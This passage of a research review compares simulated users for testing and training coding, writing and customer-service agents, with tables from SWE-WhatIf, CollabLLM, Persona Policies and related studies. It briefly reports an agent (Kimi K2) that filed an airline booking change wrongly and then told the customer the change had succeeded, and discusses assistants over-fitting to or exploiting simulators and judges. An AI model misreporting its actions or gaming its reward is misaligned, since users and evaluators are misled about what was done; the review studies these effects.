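Both message counts leave out the opening request. Suppose an agent meets 60% of the goals in a session where the real user sent five further messages. The score is 60 × 6/4 = 90 if the simulated user sends three further messages, and 60 × 6/8 = 45 if it sends seven.

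With SWE-WhatIf as the user, the agent that avoided the disliked actions won 66.3% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. It did better in 52 sessions and worse in 23. With the other simulators, it won between 50.6% and 55.6%, which is not significantly better than chance.

This is good evidence that SWE-WhatIf responds in the right direction, but weaker evidence that it is better than its rivals, because the researchers tested each simulator against chance and not against the others. It is also unclear how often the better-behaved agent would have won with real users, because agents don't always follow instructions and avoiding a mistake doesn't always save the user a message.

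### Requests the real user never made

Kim and colleagues looked for four kinds of error in the simulated users' messages. A language model labelled the replays after its labels had agreed reasonably well with a researcher's on a sample. The table shows the percentage of replays that contained each kind of error.

| Simulator | Asks too early | Asks for extra work | Fails to step in | Leaves out a request |
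|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| SWE-Interact | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| SWE-Together | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

In more than half of its replays, SWE-WhatIf asked for work that the real user never requested, such as another review, a list of the changed lines or a fresh run of the tests. These extra requests can distort an agent's score in either direction. Each message lowers the score, but an agent that reruns its tests may find a mistake it would otherwise have left in the code.

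SWE-Together had the opposite problem. When the new agent did something the script had no suitable message for, the simulated user usually accepted the work or told the agent to continue. Its messages stayed close to the real user's words, but it often failed to correct the agent when the real user would have.

### Rankings, and what the original users thought

Kim and colleagues then used SWE-WhatIf to rank five models as coding agents on 58 of the sessions. They compared the result with Agent Arena, a ranking based on real people's sessions, using Kendall's τ. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. SWE-WhatIf's ranking scored 0.80 and SWE-Together's published ranking scored 0.60. But five models form only ten pairs, so these scores mean that SWE-WhatIf's ranking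 matched Agent Arena's on nine pairs and SWE-Together's matched it on eight. A difference of one pair is too small to establish which simulator ranks agents better.

The ranking also depended on which sessions were used. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol came first in the 35 sessions where none of the user's requests depended on something that happened during the work, such as a failed test. In the other 23, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first and GPT-6 Sol came fourth. These groups are small, and each model did each task only once, but a developer should still check that the recorded sessions resemble the work the agent will do.

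In a separate study, 16 people each supplied one of their own sessions and read replays of it with three agents. They marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. Five people found the simulator wordier or more formal than they were, and three said it kept insisting on something they would have let go. These judgements are useful because they come from the people being imitated, but recognising a message as plausible is easier than predicting it, and the participants didn't write their own replies to the new agents.

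Before reading the replays, participants predicted how the three agents would rank. Afterwards, 14 of the 16 ranked them differently, and ten chose a different favourite. Kim and colleagues present this as evidence that replays can help people choose an agent. But three agents can be ranked in six ways, so if everyone's second ranking had been random, about 13 people would have changed their order and about 11 their favourite. The changes could reflect real learning or mostly noise from replays that lasted at most three exchanges.

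### Comparing simulated users with thousands of real ones

A group of simulated users may be much less varied than real people, even if each one is plausible. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks. They extracted the user's goal from each of 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations in WildChat, then had every simulator pursue the same goals in new conversations with an assistant. Twenty-two of the simulators were general language models instructed to play the user, and the other two had extra training to simulate people.

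A language model described how each user made requests, gave background, responded to the assistant and wrote, leaving out the topic so that users could be compared by behaviour. It also described the function of each message, such as asking or confirming. A second model converted each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions had similar numbers. An algorithm then sorted the real and simulated users into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.

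Let P(c) be the share of real users in cluster c and Q(c) the share of simulated ones. One measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up a term for every cluster:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) × log(P(c) / Q(c))

This is large when the simulator rarely produces behaviour that is common among real users. With natural logarithms, a cluster containing 4% of real users and 1% of simulated ones adds 0.04 × ln 4, or about 0.055. Swapping P and Q gives a measure of the opposite fault, behaviour that the simulator has invented. The Jensen–Shannon divergence captures both by comparing P and Q with their average, M:

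JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

It is 0 when the two groups are distributed identically, and its maximum is about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The table gives this measure for some of the simulators and for two of the combinations that Mehri and colleagues tried.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Another set of real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
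| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8B | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 combined | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8B combined | 0.251 | 0.401 |

On coding, the best simulator differed from real users almost nine times as much as two sets of real users differed from each other, and every simulator did worse on writing. UserLM-8B came closest on writing, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Larger models weren't always better, as the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama came closer to real users than the 70-billion-parameter version.

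Comparing the text of the conversations directly would have hidden much of this. When Mehri and colleagues did so, without using the descriptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap on coding fell from 0.246 to 0.059. They attribute the lower figure to the words and subjects that real and simulated conversations share because they have the same goals. The clusters also made sense to people. Shown two descriptions from one cluster and one from another, they picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing.

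Some of the gap may arise because the real users talked to ChatGPT models while the simulated ones talked to Qwen3.5, and people behave differently with different assistants. The comparison between two sets of real users can't measure this effect, because both sets came from WildChat.

When Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated users on coding tasks, it reproduced people who asked for alternatives, rejected a proposed solution or pointed out errors. It missed terse, businesslike users who gave blunt orders. Some of the clusters of behaviour it missed also seem to contain people who never responded to the assistant's answer. It invented behaviour such as frequent greetings and farewells, enthusiasm and thanks, much like the excessive politeness of simulated customers.

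Mehri and colleagues tried to reduce the gap by choosing one of two simulators at random for each conversation. Combining Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 lowered the gap on coding from 0.246 to 0.226, which closed about 9% of the distance between the better simulator and the figure for real users. Adding UserLM-8B to Gemini 3.1 Pro helped slightly on writing but not on coding. Combining Google's Gemma 4 31B with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaved similarly, did worse than Gemma alone. Combining simulators can help when they have different faults, but it can't add behaviour that neither produces.

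The study didn't test whether a smaller gap leads to more accurate results for the agents, which is the more important question for a developer who wants to compare them.

### Spoiling simulated users on purpose

Researchers can also check whether a test of simulators can detect a bad one. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Hengguang Zhou, I-Hung Hsu and colleagues deliberately degraded simulated users in ten ways. They used real sessions in which people and agents produced work such as web apps, games and documents. For each session, they ran one replay with a normal simulated user and one with a degraded user, keeping the agent the same.

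They scored both replays with five test suites. One was their own, and they adapted the others from SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together and the Sim2Real study by Xuhui Zhou and colleagues, who created the User-Sim Index. They counted a suite as detecting a fault if at least one of its scores was reliably lower for the spoiled users.

| Fault in the simulated user | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together | Sim2Real | New suite |
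|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Stays dissatisfied even with good work | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approves broken work | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Stops too early | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| States all requirements at the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pursues a different goal | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Forgets fixed requirements | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
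| Writes in a different style | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Helps the agent find bugs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Switches language | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Total detected | 6 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

No earlier suite detected more than six faults, but together they detected nine, missing only favouritism towards one agent. A developer could therefore learn a good deal by using several existing suites.

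The adapted Sim2Real suite had a single score for behaviour across a group of conversations, and left out the parts of the User-Sim Index that compare success rates and survey answers. It therefore had only one chance to detect each fault, while a suite with several scores had several. It detected none of the faults, which is a good reason not to rely on one summary score, but doesn't show that the full index would have missed them all.

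The new suite's perfect total is also less impressive because Hengguang Zhou and colleagues chose the faults themselves and designed the suite in response to what earlier suites had missed. Another group would need to test it on faults its designers had not seen.

Some of the new suite's successes were narrow. When a simulated user stopped too early, the normal replay scored better on the suite's most sensitive measure in only 56% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The suite's measure of similarity to the real population improved, because the normal simulated users talked for longer than real people and cutting their conversations short made them look more realistic.

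A suite that detects a fault on average may also be poor at identifying individual bad conversations. For the five faults that changed an individual user's goal, requirements, style, language or role, the researchers set a threshold that only 5% of the spoiled replays could pass. Even with the suite's best score for this purpose, only 10% of the normal replays passed. Reading a few transcripts is not a dependable check either, since human raters given a normal and a spoiled replay identified the spoiled one with 56% accuracy, counting "unsure" as half right.

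### Three levels of checking

The new suite checks simulators at three levels, starting with whether they rank agents correctly. A language model labels the user's reactions, and each agent's satisfaction score rises when the user accepts its work or ends the session and falls when the user corrects or rejects the work. The researchers compare the resulting ranking with one based on about 1,000 real sessions per agent.

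One replayed session shows why a simulated user needs to do more than sound natural. The real user had asked for a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced both images, while another supplied only written prompts for making them with a different program. The simulated user called both results "perfect", so its feedback didn't show that only one agent had made what the user asked for.

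The second level compares simulated and real users as populations. It covers what users do in their messages, how long their conversations are, how often they complain after an error, and how much information comes from them rather than the agent. In a session about a display for a computer game, the real user complained that "its just like not updating". A simulated user with the same goal named a programming mistake and proposed the code to fix it. Such simulated users would give an agent technical help that many real customers couldn't.

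The third level checks whether each simulated user keeps the real person's goal, requirements and manner. In one session, the real user repeatedly asked for an image in 8K resolution. The simulated user noticed that the agent's image had a much lower resolution, but decided it was good enough.

Hengguang Zhou and colleagues applied the suite to six simulators, using 351 real sessions. They built three of the simulators themselves, which work from a profile of the real user and run on Anthropic's Sonnet 5 or OpenAI's Terra or Luna. The others came from SimulatorArena, τ²-bench (the successor to τ-bench) and MIMESIS, by Phan and colleagues. Each level is scored out of 100.

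| Simulator | Ranking agents | Population | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Profile-based, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulator came first at all three levels. The Sonnet 5 simulator behaved most like the real population, but SimulatorArena's ranked the agents more accurately. Of the 36 possible pairs among the nine agents, SimulatorArena's simulator put about 30 in the right order (Kendall's τ = 0.67), and the Sonnet 5 simulator about 26 (τ = 0.44). These figures may be too high, because the same language model labelled the real and simulated reactions, and any bias it had towards an agent could have affected both rankings.

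The third level may also penalise a simulated user for reacting sensibly to a different agent. In another session about a YouTube channel, the real user asked for a topic that was popular but not crowded, and settled on alternate history after the original agent proposed it. In the replay, the simulated user chose internet mysteries. The new suite rated this a major departure from the user's goal, while it received full marks on the scores from VISTA and SWE-Together. The opening request mentioned neither topic, so if the agent in the replay never proposed alternate history, the real user might also have chosen something else.

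In a direct test, people would return to their own projects with a new agent and write their replies before seeing the simulator's. Kim and colleagues' 16 participants would have been suitable, since the replayed sessions were their own.

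## Writing assistants trained on role-played or learned users

An unrealistic simulated user can do more harm in training than in testing, because the agent adapts to it. To measure this, Suh and colleagues trained copies of one assistant on different simulated users, then asked people to write with the assistants. People liked the assistant trained on role-played users no better than the untrained one. A year earlier, *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) had reported clear gains with people after training on role-played users. The two studies used the same role-play prompt and similar writing tasks, so their differences help show when training on role-played users works.

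### How the training worked

Suh and colleagues gave the simulated user in each practice conversation an intent, such as converting a website to a PDF file, which the assistant had to work out from the messages. A language model had written these intents by summarising what users wanted in real conversations from WildChat. Each practice conversation had at most five exchanges, a limit that covers 91% of the conversations in WildChat.

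The two judge models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.1, read the intent along with the conversation. Each gave a score out of 10 based on whether the assistant's replies addressed the intent and were useful and clear. The average of the two scores was the reward.

The researchers updated the assistant with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a kind of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. The assistant held five conversations about each intent, and each conversation received an "advantage". In the method's usual form, this is

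advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the five conversations score 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, the average is 7. The update makes the assistant's replies in the best conversation more probable and those in the worst one less probable, while the other three have no effect. A difficult request doesn't count against the assistant, since all five conversations share it. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations and took three days on eight graphics processors.

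Suh and colleagues compared four main simulated users, all built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. The basic role-played user followed the prompt from CollabLLM, which included instructions to be vague at first, make little effort and occasionally make mistakes. A second opened with a real person's first message from WildChat and role-played the rest. A third did the same but also drew a persona at random for each conversation, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The fourth, the learned user, also opened with a real first message. The assistant was always trained from the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

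### What 283 people preferred

People tried three of the assistants: the untrained one, the one trained on the basic role-played user and the one trained on the learned user. Each of the 283 participants worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, on a topic they chose from a list. On each of at least five turns, they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, picked one and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply.

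The assistant trained on the learned user won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained one (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%), counting a tie as half a win. It also won 57.3% of comparisons with the assistant trained on the role-played user (53.4% to 61.1%). The assistant trained on the role-played user won only 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one (46.5% to 54.9%).

A preference of 58% is a modest improvement. Over five turns, a person would pick the trained assistant's reply over the untrained one's 2.9 times on average, compared with 2.5 times if the two were equally good. The percentage doesn't measure how much better the preferred replies were. Participants often described the assistant trained on the learned user as more personal and natural, but some found its replies too long when they wanted something brief. They found the role-play-trained assistant thorough and polished,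 but often stiff and too reliant on bullet points.

Training on role-played users may still have helped slightly, because the interval around the 50.6% includes a small gain. The 57.3% can't be attributed entirely to the learned user's replies, because the learned user opened with real messages in training, whereas the role-played user in this comparison wrote its own. An assistant trained on a role-played user with real openings would have been a closer match, but people never tried one.

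The confidence intervals also cover only variation among participants and their conversations. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant per simulated user, and repeating reinforcement learning from the same starting point can produce somewhat different assistants. They repeated the comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and found the same order in automated tests, which makes it less likely that the order was due to chance variation in training.

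### Testing with an unfamiliar simulated user

An assistant overfitted to its training partner should do worse with a different one. To test this, Suh and colleagues paired each assistant with every simulated user and with a second learned user, trained on later WildChat conversations in which people mostly talked to newer models. The table shows the judges' average scores, converted to a 0–100 scale.

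| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained on basic role-played user | Trained on role-played user with real openings and personas | Trained on learned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-played | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-played, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-played, real openings and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
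| Second learned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained on the basic role-played user scored 88.5 with that user but only 72.9 with the learned one. The untrained assistant's score also fell, from 68.5 to 60.9, so part of the drop occurred because the learned user is harder to satisfy. Compared with the untrained assistant's scores, training added 20.0 points with the role-played user but only 12.0 with the learned one, so two-fifths of the gain did not carry over to the learned user.

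The assistant trained on the learned user kept almost all of its gain when tested with the basic role-played user, which it had not trained with. It scored 20.2 points above the untrained assistant in that test, compared with 21.6 points when tested with the learned user. A developer who had tested only with the basic role-played user would have seen scores of 88.5 and 88.7 and concluded that the choice of training partner didn't matter.

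The difference also grew as conversations went on. In tests with the learned user, replies scored lower in later turns, and scores fell faster for an assistant trained on a role-played user with real openings than for the one trained on the learned user. In tests with the role-played user, both assistants' scores stayed roughly level. A short test with a cooperative simulated user would therefore have missed most of the problem.

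Suh and colleagues suggest cross-simulator testing as a practical substitute for tests with people. It revealed the over-fitting but still overstated how useful the basic role-played user was for training. Even when tested with the learned user, the assistant trained on the role-played user scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, but people showed no clear preference for it. This may be because the assistant had also over-fitted to the judges, since the same judges supplied the reward in training and scored these tests. Changing only the simulated user can't reveal this, so a cross-simulator test should also use new judges.

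Phan and colleagues ran a cross-simulator test with more capable simulated users, training one agent with GPT-5.5 playing the user and another with their learned user, MIMESIS. They tested both agents in eight simulated environments with nine simulated users that neither had trained with. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. Five of the nine were general models playing the user, so the result doesn't depend on the test users resembling MIMESIS. But the test included no real users, and Suh and colleagues' results suggest that an advantage across simulators may shrink or disappear with them.

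### Personas, larger simulators and real openings

Testing every version with people would have been expensive, so Suh and colleagues compared the versions on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations. The assistant reads a conversation up to the user's latest message and writes one reply. Three models not used in training then check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements written for that task.

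| Training | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-played user | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-played user with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| The same with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| The same with personas, on a newer 32B model | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Learned user, 7B | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Learned user, 14B | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Learned user, 32B | 64.8% | 75.0% |
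| Real conversations, no simulated user | 61.0% | 67.9% |

Making the role-played user more realistic helped, but most of the improvement came from the real first message. When personas were also added, the resulting assistant won 51.0% of comparisons with the one trained without them, which is within the margin of error. Personas did help in the longer conversations of the cross-simulator test, where they raised the assistant's score with the learned user from 78.2 to 80.3. The learned user of the same size still produced a better assistant on both tests.

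Using a larger simulator improved the assistant more when the simulated user was learned than when it was role-played. The assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter learned user beat the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter version in 56.8% of comparisons. For role-played users with personas, the same increase in size gave a win rate of 53.3%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. An even split of 50% is just outside that margin, so a small gain seems more likely than none, although Suh and colleagues conclude that larger role-played users bring no gain.

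A larger model may write more fluently without sounding more like the person it plays. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) tested how well models could pass as a particular real user. GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B did barely better than an 8-billion-parameter model, partly because they wrote long, heavily hedged messages that sounded like an assistant. But in a learned user, a larger model has more capacity to learn how people write, and Suh and colleagues' larger learned users predicted people's messages more accurately.

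It isn't clear which aspects of realism matter most for training an assistant. Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of how closely simulated messages resembled real ones with the WildBench results of the assistants trained on them. Scores for message length, similarity of meaning and ending conversations at the right time roughly matched the ranking of the assistants, while scores for word length and capitalisation did not. Role-played users almost never ended a conversation. With so few simulators, these patterns are only suggestive, but they give developers little reason to work on making capitalisation realistic.

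A later experiment found a much smaller advantage for learned users. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and tested it on WildBench. The untrained assistant met 28.8% of the requirements. Training on a role-played user raised this to 39.8%, and training on a learned user to 40.6%. In Suh and colleagues' runs with an assistant of that size, training on the role-played user with real openings gave 37.8%, and training on the learned user gave 42.9%.

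Both groups used real first messages in these comparisons, so the first messages don't explain the difference. Naous and colleagues used smaller models to simulate users and had their judge score every reply instead of the whole conversation. Either choice could have narrowed the gap. They didn't test their assistants with people, so the 58.1% result has no direct replication.

### Where a better simulated user made no difference

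On WildBench, the assistant trained on the learned user and the one trained on the basic role-played user did about equally well in mathematics and in coding and debugging. The former's advantage was largest in creative writing (12.9 percentage points), role play (11.8) and editing (10.2). Training on the learned user produced no significant change in the assistant's numerical accuracy, correctness of code or keeping to a required length and format.

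Suh and colleagues' explanation is that a small model either can or can't find the correct answer to a maths problem, and practice with users doesn't add the missing skill. Success in creative writing depends more on working out what the user wants. A more realistic simulated user is therefore unlikely to fix an assistant that fails because it can't do the work.

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without any simulated user. It read real WildChat conversations up to one of the person's messages and wrote a single reply, which the same judges scored. On WildBench, it did about as well as the assistant trained on the 14-billion-parameter learned user, and better than all those trained on role-played users of that size. This method has an advantage on WildBench because the test also consists of writing one reply to a real conversation. In full simulated conversations, the assistant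 trained on the learned user scored higher, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100.

Given these results, role-played users are a poor choice for a developer who already has real conversations, at least for general chat. Training directly on those conversations is simpler. The argument for a learned user depends on longer conversations, where an early question can help several turns later.

### How CollabLLM gained from role-played users

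Wu and colleagues wanted assistants to ask about a vague request instead of guessing. They started with Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini play the user. For writing tasks, the simulated user had a finished article as its goal and was supposed to guide the assistant towards it without copying it out. The reward for a conversation was

reward = similarity to the goal article − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

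For writing tasks, the penalty λ was 0.0001 per token (the word fragments that models read and write), so a conversation of 2,000 tokens lost 0.2. A judge model rated interactivity from 0 to 1, based largely on whether the assistant asked relevant questions. To score a single reply, the researchers simulated three ways the conversation might continue over the next two exchanges and averaged the rewards. A useful question could therefore score well even though it produced no text for the article.

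They tested the result with 201 people, using the same three kinds of writing as the later study. Each person had at least eight exchanges with only one of three assistants: CollabLLM, the untrained model, or the untrained model with instructions to ask questions. Participants rated the document and the conversation from 1 to 10.

CollabLLM's documents received an average rating of 8.50. User satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the untrained model, and people spent 10.4% less time. They also spent 15.6% less time than with the model that was only told to ask questions, which some participants found repetitive. So the training did more than teach the assistant to ask questions at every opportunity.

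The study was fairly small for this design, with about 60 people per assistant, judging by the published percentages. CollabLLM's document was rated very good by 56.9% of people, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about zero to 35 points. The evidence on engagement is firmer. CollabLLM was highly engaging for 63.8% of people, compared with 42.6% for the untrained model, and the confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly 4 to 39 points.

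### Why the two studies came out differently

Wu and colleagues never trained an assistant on a learned user, so CollabLLM doesn't show that role-played users are as good as learned ones. Their study compares a complete training method with no training, whereas Suh and colleagues isolated the effect of the simulated user. The remaining question is why role-played users seemed to help in one study but not the other.

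The most likely explanation is CollabLLM's reward, which directly favoured shorter conversations and good questions. People in its study finished sooner and found the assistant more engaging. Asking good questions and keeping conversations short can be useful even if the simulated user is unrealistic. In Wu and colleagues' simulated writing tests of CollabLLM, the version that scored highest for interactivity raised that score from 46 to 92 out of 100, while similarity to the goal article rose only from 32.2 to 36.8.

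Suh and colleagues' judges instead scored general helpfulness, using a scoring guide adapted from CollabLLM. Wu and colleagues had found that rewarding helpfulness worked less well than their own reward, but they scored individual replies, whereas Suh and colleagues scored whole conversations. Still, a reward that doesn't specify the desired habit may leave the assistant more room to learn what pleases a particular simulated user.

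CollabLLM also learned from a stronger model, whereas Suh and colleagues' assistant learned only from its own attempts. Wu and colleagues first had GPT-4o play the assistant in practice conversations, then trained the smaller model on the better replies. Imitating these replies alone raised interactivity on writing tasks from 46 to 68, almost half of the total gain, so some of what people liked may have come from GPT-4o.

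The tests with people differed too. Participants in the CollabLLM study were told to make a genuine effort to answer the assistant's questions, which would help an assistant that asks many. Each participant also used one assistant throughout, so the benefit of an early question could build up. In Suh and colleagues' study, both assistants continued from whichever reply the participant had picked. If one assistant asked a good question and the participant answered it, the other could use the answer in the next turn. This would make any advantage from asking good questions harder to detect.

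The difference in size, 8 billion parameters versus 3 billion, is a weaker explanation, because the smaller assistant could learn from simulated conversations and did improve with people when it trained on the learned user. Training one assistant on each kind of simulated user, both with CollabLLM's reward, and then testing them with people would show how much each choice contributes.

### Role-played users who know the answer

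Another experiment suggests that a role-played user can be good enough when the reward is specific. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask about missing details before sending a description to an image generator. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as a short request. A role-played user had the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The reward was the share of the missing details that appeared in the assistant's final description.

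In simulation, training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2% when the assistant could ask one question for each missing detail. When it could ask nothing, the trained assistant recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses.

The researchers then tested both assistants with 76 people in 456 rounds, following a plan they had registered in advance. Each person looked at a picture, wrote a request for a copy of it and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. With the trained assistant, the final descriptions and images moved significantly closer to the originals. People answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. But the questions and answers were longer, so people read and wrote more text overall.

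The role-played user had an easier job here than in Suh and colleagues' experiment. It only had to report facts from a description, much like the simulated colleagues who answered from a document, and the reward counted how many details were recovered. A writer who dislikes a draft may not know why, so there is no list of details to check.

Pranav M R and colleagues measured this success with an automatic similarity measure, not the participants' judgments. They also compared the trained assistant only with the untrained one, so a learned user might have worked better still. Their simulation failed to predict when people would stop. They trained a second assistant on impatient simulated users, but it did no better with such users than the first. Real people's patience seemed to depend on whether the questions were useful, which the simulated users' random stopping points didn't capture.

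### How far the writing results extend

Suh and colleagues experimented with 3-billion-parameter assistants, which are very small by the standards of 2026. A much stronger assistant might already handle vague or changeable users well, and so gain less from training with a realistic simulator. It might also be better at finding and exploiting a simulated user's habits, which would make realism more important. Experiments with such small models can't show which effect is larger.

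The study with people covered only writing in English, where the assistant had no tools to use or records to change. It measured which reply people preferred, not whether the finished document was effective. A participant can prefer a warmer, more detailed reply even if it makes the personal statement less likely to succeed with its reader. The difference between preference and success matters more in customer service, because people in τ-bench conversations rated passed and failed runs almost equally highly.

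A learned user can also become less realistic as the assistant's training proceeds. Suh and colleagues' learned user was trained on people's replies to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. As the new assistant changes, it may write messages unlike any that people in those records answered, and the learned user then has to extrapolate. Even in ordinary use, the learned user sometimes repeated its previous message, so the researchers had their software detect repeats and generate a new message.

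They propose starting each practice conversation partway through a real one and simulating only the next few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. But an assistant trained on so few turns might never learn to ask a question whose benefit comes later. Another option is to release the improved assistant, collect new conversations and retrain the learned user on them, though this brings back some of the live data collection that simulation was meant to avoid.

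Learned users are also harder to use with agents that use tools, because a learned user trained on ordinary chats struggles to follow the long, detailed instructions that a simulated customer needs. Developers of these agents have therefore mostly kept using role-played customers, and some have tried to make them more difficult.

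## Customer-service agents trained on more difficult simulated customers

The customers simulated by language models in τ-bench are mostly too easy to serve. Developers can make them harder, either to test agents or to train them better. Several groups have now tried this, but only one tested its trained agents with real people. The agent that had practised on difficult customers did somewhat better in that test, but the difference could be due to chance.

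### Adding impatience to a simulated customer

In *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (2025), He, Kumar and colleagues made simulated customers impatient, confused, sceptical or incoherent. The simplest way to do this is to put the trait in the customer's instructions, but annotators who compared the customer's first four and last four messages found that traits set this way had faded in 94.3% of conversations.

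The researchers therefore changed the model's internal activity instead. As a language model reads and writes, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers took four pairs of replies that differed only in one trait, such as impatience. For each pair, they subtracted the average activations of the calmer reply from those of the more impatient one. The average of the four differences is a direction v that represents impatience. While the model plays the customer, software multiplies v by a number α and adds the result to the activations at a chosen layer. A larger α makes the customer more impatient. With this method, traits held steady in 24.8% of conversations and grew stronger in 52.4%.

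A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, simulated these customers in τ-bench's shop and airline tasks and in new telecoms and telehealth tasks. The table shows how much each agent's success rate fell, averaged over the four traits.

| Agent | Airline | Shop | Telecoms and telehealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 13.2% | 2.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o | 5.7% | 28.1% | 12.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 8.7% | 30.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 39.6% | 19.9% |

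These are relative falls, so a 40% fall would take a success rate of 60% down to 36%. The customer trait that lowered success rates most varied by agent. In the shop, it was impatience for GPT-5 and confusion for Kimi K2.

In one airline task, a customer named Omar Davis wants to move all his business-class bookings to economy. Kimi K2 completed the task with the ordinary simulated customer. The altered customer complained about having to give any details, and the agent offered to help with an "upgrade to economy". It then called the booking tool with the cabin still set to business and told the customer that the change to economy had gone through.

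That is a serious fault, and it could plausibly happen with a real customer. But the simulated customer seems to have ended the chat after this one booking, although its goal covered all of them, so some of the measured fall may come from simulated customers that lost track of their task. A low success rate can also result from a poor simulator. When Phan and colleagues tested a GPT-5.5 agent, it succeeded in 82% to 84% of runs with three leading models as customers, but in fewer than half with two small general-purpose Qwen models.

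Annotators for He and colleagues compared the simulated conversations only with one another, so the study doesn't show how common such customers are or how closely they resemble real ones. The results are useful for finding faults but not for forecasting a failure rate. The researchers didn't train any agents, and none of the agents they tested dealt with a real person.

### Persona Policies

Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, wanted difficult behaviour to come from real conversations instead of a fixed list of traits. In their method, Persona Policies, a computer program writes personas for simulated customers, and a language model repeatedly rewrites the program. (A "persona policy" is a set of instructions on how the customer should talk, and has nothing to do with the agent's policy.) The first version of the program contained four behaviours: being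 terse, sceptical, frustrated or ambiguous. Each round of the search has five steps:

1. For a given task, the program has a language model invent five to ten customers together, with each behaviour switched on or off. It then expands each one into detailed instructions, which are added to the simulated customer's usual ones. The customer's goal and facts are supposed to stay the same.
2. Each customer attempts the task with the same agent, Google's Gemma 4 31B. A round covers five tasks, which makes 25 to 50 rollouts.
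3. Software converts each customer's messages into 19 numbers, such as the average words per message and how often the customer pushes back. It uses these to score the program for human-likeness and for coverage of real behaviour.
4. A language model reads the scores along with the most and least human-like conversations, and writes a critique.
5. A language model uses the critique to rewrite the program, including its list of behaviours.

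The search ran for up to 70 rounds. It kept the best program found for each combination of human-likeness and coverage, to avoid converging on one kind of customer too soon.

The human-likeness score is the average probability that a classifier assigns to a simulated customer being human. The researchers trained the classifier to distinguish real people's conversations from those of the default simulator. For the shop and airline tasks, they used Zhou and colleagues' human conversations.

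A program could score well on this measure by producing ten versions of the same curt customer. It could also exploit the classifier's blind spots. The classifier has learned only what separates people from the default simulator, so it may accept an odd customer who resembles neither. Chopra and colleagues therefore added coverage, which treats each customer's 19 numbers as a point in space:

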